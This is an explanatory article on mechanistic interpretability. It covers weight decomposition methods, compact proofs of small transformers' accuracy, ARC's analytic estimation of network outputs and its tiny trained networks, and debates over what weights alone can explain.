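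They also used ASPD to split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and study a well-known circuit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads detect the repeated name, and that others use this information to stop later heads from copying it. ASPD found components for several of these steps. In one of the heads that suppress the repeated name, removing a single pair of query and key components greatly weakened the head's attention to that name. Some components were broader than the circuit seemed to require. For example, one responded to any token after a name, not just the token after "John".

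Cao and colleagues also mention sparse weight decomposition, which rewrites matrices as products of sparse ones, and consider its interpretability limited.

### Decomposing only what some inputs need

Vigouroux and Sharkey keep VPD's tests but reduce the computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that matter for chosen inputs. They put the rest of each matrix into one large leftover component.

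Simply running the method on the chosen inputs doesn't work, because they may cover only some of the directions in activation space, and what a component does in the other directions is then arbitrary. In the two-input layer, suppose x₂ is 0 in every chosen input. A component that reads the direction (1, 0) and one that reads (1, 5) are then indistinguishable, but on the input (0, 1) they give 0 and 5. Removing the wrong one would change the model's behaviour on text the researchers never looked at.

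Their solution is to train on general text at the same time. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove the leftover component, so the small components have to perform the computation. On general text, the leftover component stays in place and the penalty on importance still applies, which discourages interference from the small components where they aren't needed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the components for CSS, the language for styling web pages, from the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. They found 1,638 components, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model with only these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6 nats, but diverged by at least 2 nats on every other language they tried. One component was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it must depend on more than the whitespace.

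They also decomposed a 12-layer model on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". They picked two pairs of components, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code, while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a successful removal because the components were not trained to be swapped. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge.

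Each component they find covers only the directions that the chosen inputs use, so the components differ from those of a full decomposition. The choice of text therefore partly determines the components. The other methods also depend on the choice of text, though less visibly. VPD uses the Pile to determine which components matter and how finely to divide them, and the network that predicts their importance takes activations as input. ASPD learns both its switches and its components from activations on a sample of text.

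The requirement that the components add up to the model's weights is the only one of VPD's four that can be checked without running the model on any text. Both splits of the two-by-two matrix and the lookup table meet this requirement.

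## What can be proved or estimated from the weights alone

A network's weights are the same for every input, so we might hope to get explanations from them that don't depend on inputs. People can mean at least four things by this:

- nobody used data to find the explanation;
- it holds for every input in a stated domain;
- it holds on average over a stated distribution of inputs;
- it gives the network's parts a meaning without referring to the world outside the network.

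Network B, one of the XOR networks, computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). We can prove from the weights alone that its output is |x₁ − x₂| for all real inputs. To calculate its average output, we also need the input distribution. The average is ½ if the four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, and ⅓ if the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. The weights also don't show what x₁ and x₂ represent, which could be the positions of light switches or temperatures.

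Larger networks have too many cases for this kind of algebra, so researchers have tried proving weaker statements or estimating averages without proof.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which makes 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points and ran each one on every input, finding an average accuracy of 99.92%. Testing every input proves a network's accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations per network.

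To find shorter proofs, they multiplied weight matrices together and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

For a network that does exactly this and nothing else, the hardest sequences are those like 40, 39, 39, 39, where the right answer appears once and a wrong answer appears three times. The head still puts 3.44/(3.44 + 3) ≈ 53% of its attention on 40, so the network outputs 40. The network is right on every input if each number gets more than three times as much attention as the one below it. We could check this condition with 63 comparisons instead of running the network on all 16.8 million inputs.

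The real networks also contain small effects that don't fit this description. For example, the last number in the sequence affects the output directly, bypassing the attention head. Gross and colleagues handle such effects with "pessimal ablation", which replaces a part of the network with whatever would hurt accuracy most. If the altered network still gives the right answer, the real network must give it too.

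Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network with the same architecture, this number can't exceed that network's accuracy. A mistaken interpretation of the network can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy much lower than the true accuracy, but it can't make the guarantee false.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 strategies for proving how accurately a small network picks the largest number in a sequence. One strategy simplifies the sequences so that there are fewer cases to check. Whether the right answer beats a particular wrong one depends on a sum with one term for each position. In the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, we can replace both 5 and 9 with whichever of them helps the right answer less, and the sum cannot rise. The proof also assumes the worst order, to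 cover small effects of position. It therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Some sequences that the network gets right fail this stricter test, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
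| Consider only two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also reduce the attention scores to one main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also use a cheaper limit on the error this causes | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second strategy takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the guarantee falls quickly and the number of operations falls only a little. The last two strategies should scale better to larger networks, but at this size they need about as many operations as the third.

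Understanding the network can recover some of the lost accuracy. Suppose y is 0 or 1, and one part of a network adds 10y to a logit while another subtracts 10y. The two always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 from the first and −10 from the second, for a total of −10. If we know that the second part depends almost entirely on y, we can add its average for each y to the first part before taking worst cases, so that the two cancel in the proof as well. A version of this trick raised the third strategy's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

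Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the quantities that must still be read off from the network. Running every input leaves about 2³⁰, one for each of 64 logits on each input, while the second strategy leaves about 2¹⁴. Guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, even when the proofs were equally long. This suggests that the guarantee partly measures how faithful an explanation is.

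### What unexplained noise costs

Even small leftover effects can prevent a guarantee. In the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the right answer, 40, gets 53% of the attention, and 39 gets 47%. Copying a number raises its logit about 22 above the others on average, so 40 beats 39 by about 1.5. The direct effect of the last number changes each logit by about 2.5. If we know only the size of these changes, we have to assume that they could raise the logit for 39 by 2.5 and lower the logit for 40 by 2.5. We then have to count the sequence as wrong, even if the actual changes wouldn't affect the answer.

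The problem gets worse when errors pass through several matrices. Attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues reduced each one to its main pattern and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way. Their limit on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, 100 random errors of ±0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but they add up to 1 if they all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a particular network.

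Gross and colleagues repeated the approach on 604 networks for other values of K. In Yip and colleagues' analysis of modular addition, the provable error limit was also far above the measured error. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. So far, compact proofs have worked on very simple tasks, for which someone can write down the right answer to every input. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

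### Estimating an average without running the network

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that are usually right. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, has been developing such estimates and hopes to predict rare and dangerous behaviour that AI systems might never show in tests. ARC requires its estimates to be "mechanistic", which one of its researchers explains as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

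Network B is small enough that we can calculate its average output by hand. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their difference is then normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √2. The average of a ReLU applied to this difference is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or 0.56. The network adds two such units, so its average output is 1.13. Estimating this average by running the network on random inputs would take about 5,700 inputs for a typical error of 1%.

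In a deeper network, the sums that enter later neurons no longer follow a bell curve exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them layer by layer. It uses an exact formula for multiplication by a weight matrix. For the nonlinear functions, it uses polynomial approximations and drops the smallest terms.

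Each neuron adds up signals from many others, so these sums approach a bell curve as the network gets wider. With cumulants up to order K and n neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. (The proof covers polynomial functions in place of ReLUs.)

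On ReLU networks with random weights, 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, sampling did better than the version of the method that tracked cumulants up to order 4.

The cumulant method is especially useful for rare events. In one test, researchers used it to estimate how often an output neuron's value would exceed 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, guessing a probability of zero is better than sampling for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method's relative error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

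Depth remains a problem for these methods. In 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve on them, and its first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. A participant, jamesrahenry, reports in *predicting a network without running* that purely analytic methods lost to carefully designed sampling. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard analytic method would have placed about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, sampling overtook the analytic approach at about 24 layers for networks 64 neurons wide, and beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 wide. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced wider and shallower networks for the second phase, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entry from that phase, averages analytic and sampling estimates, giving the analytic one three times as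 much weight.

ARC has applied the same idea to other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that the method roughly matched or beat sampling at counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but not at estimating a matrix quantity called the permanent.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Random weights are the easy case because training hasn't arranged them for any task. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, including several trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These recurrent networks read one number at a time and update a few hidden units.

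The smallest has two hidden units and ten parameters, and reads two numbers. From its weights, ARC worked out that it approximates a network that never makes a mistake:

after x₀: ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)

after x₁: ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The last two units are the same as network B's, and whichever is active indicates which number is smaller. In the trained network, the coefficients of the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,048 in the regions that matter, which slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers. ARC calculated from this tilt that the network should be wrong on about one in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 inputs, close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs for the same precision.

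ARC also tests for full understanding with surprise accounting, which adds up how unlikely the facts in an explanation would have been by chance and compares the total with how much selection training had to apply to the weights. Here ARC checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the weights (14 bits), which coefficient was larger in four regions (4 bits), and the near-equality of two pairs of coefficients (22 bits). ARC considers the total, 40 bits, a plausible amount of selection for training to have performed, so it counts this network as fully understood.

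For a network with four hidden units, three numbers and 32 parameters, ARC roughly matched sampling by taking advantage of approximate symmetries in the weights. The next network it studied in depth has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers, and has 432 parameters. Two of its units, u and v, keep track of the largest number so far:

new u = ReLU(u + v)

new v = ReLU(x − u − v)

Starting from zero, the sequence 3, 9, 7 takes (u, v) to (0, 3), then (3, 6), then (9, 0). The sum u + v is 3, 9 and 9, which is the largest number so far at each step. Other units approximately track the largest number with one position left out. This helps find the second-largest number, because leaving out 3, 9 and 7 in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9, and the one that differs, 7, is the second largest. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the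 trained one.

But ARC still can't estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling, and would consider doing so a major research breakthrough. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that ARC hasn't explained, and the errors in its approximate descriptions add up. A list of sensible features evidently isn't enough to explain why even a 432-parameter network works as well as it does.

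In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve a set of maths problems. He thinks it very likely that an explanation that would allow such predictions exists. He gives less than even odds to ARC's other bet, that finding explanations isn't much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He puts the chance of ARC reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%.

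### What the inputs stand for

Wu and colleagues could write their input distribution as a formula, but nobody has a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot. Averages over realistic inputs therefore need data, as the effectiveness scores for virtual weights did. The researcher at ARC accepts that one has to measure how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. He argues that measuring the world's data is safer than measuring the model, because training has optimised the model, but not the data, to look good and perhaps even to fool people.

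A more basic objection is that the same weights can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. Suppose network B receives readings from two altimeters, and a large output triggers a warning that they disagree. The network is then a safety device, but it would be a hazard if a large output switched the warning off. Even if we know exactly what the weights compute, we can't tell from them alone how the output is used.

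One reply is that a network that works well must contain some information about the data it learned from. For example, if someone replaced the numbers from 0 to 63 with random symbols in the networks that find the largest number, we could still recover their order from the weights, because the attention head favours larger numbers. In a language model, the vocabulary also connects the weights to actual text, which is how Dunefsky and colleagues identified their feature for Polish surnames.

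This reply has limits. The order of the symbols doesn't show whether they stand for sizes, dates or military ranks, and it took someone familiar with Polish surnames to recognise "kowski". Training can also discard any information that doesn't help with the task. For example, network A's hidden layer discards the order of its inputs.

It is even harder to find what a network should have learned but didn't. If a network that recommends drug doses never received data on patients' kidneys, nothing in its weights will show that kidneys matter. Someone has to know about medicine to notice the omission. ARC's plan likewise needs a mathematical definition of good and bad outcomes from outside the network. The researcher reports having spent very little time on this part of the plan recently.

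We can find some explanations without data, prove some for every input in a domain, and calculate averages for a supplied distribution. We can't determine what the inputs and outputs stand for from the weights alone.

### Understanding how the network learned

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that trained weights may be the wrong thing to study. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand that code. The trained network has millions of weights, which we can inspect but do not understand. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through their architecture, objective and learning rule.

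Their main argument is that some knowledge can't be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out much that a strong player needs. People also know many separate facts about everyday objects, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No general principle would let us derive these facts. If a network needs many facts of this kind, any description short enough to understand will omit much of what makes it work.

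The modular-addition networks are a partial counterexample. The circles are not apparent from their training code, and researchers found a short explanation by studying the weights. But addition follows a simple rule, unlike facts about balloons. Studying how the networks learn also helped, since He, Wang and colleagues traced each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights.

Knowing how a network learned doesn't replace knowing what it learned. Networks trained with the same code used different frequencies. Someone with the code, the data and the random seed could reproduce a network exactly, but only by repeating the training. The researcher at ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without any training data. In principle, a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines everything about AlphaZero, but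 getting an answer from that description takes an enormous amount of computation.

ARC wants to monitor a network's training and record structure as it forms, in case the finished weights are too scrambled to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. This concern supports Lillicrap and Kording's emphasis on learning, though ARC still aims to explain the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually find a language for describing trained networks compactly.

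### How far causal evidence reaches

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability claims generalise only as far as their causal evidence. They distinguish three levels of evidence, and evidence at one level doesn't justify claims at the next. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Observation can show that certain activations predict refusal. Intervention can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim concerns a particular case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a request it obeyed.

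With access to the weights, researchers can rerun an input with any activation changed and calculate the answer to a counterfactual question about that run. The answer doesn't extend to other inputs, but a proof can cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues' guarantees cover all 16.8 million sequences of the stated kind without running them, though they concern only accuracy and don't apply to other sequences.

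Even then, more than one explanation may remain possible. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, an input of (0.5, 0.5) distinguishes networks A and B, which give identical answers on the original four inputs. To separate concepts such as sentiment and topic, researchers need texts in which only one of them changes. If the two always change together, researchers can't tell which one a direction in the model represents.
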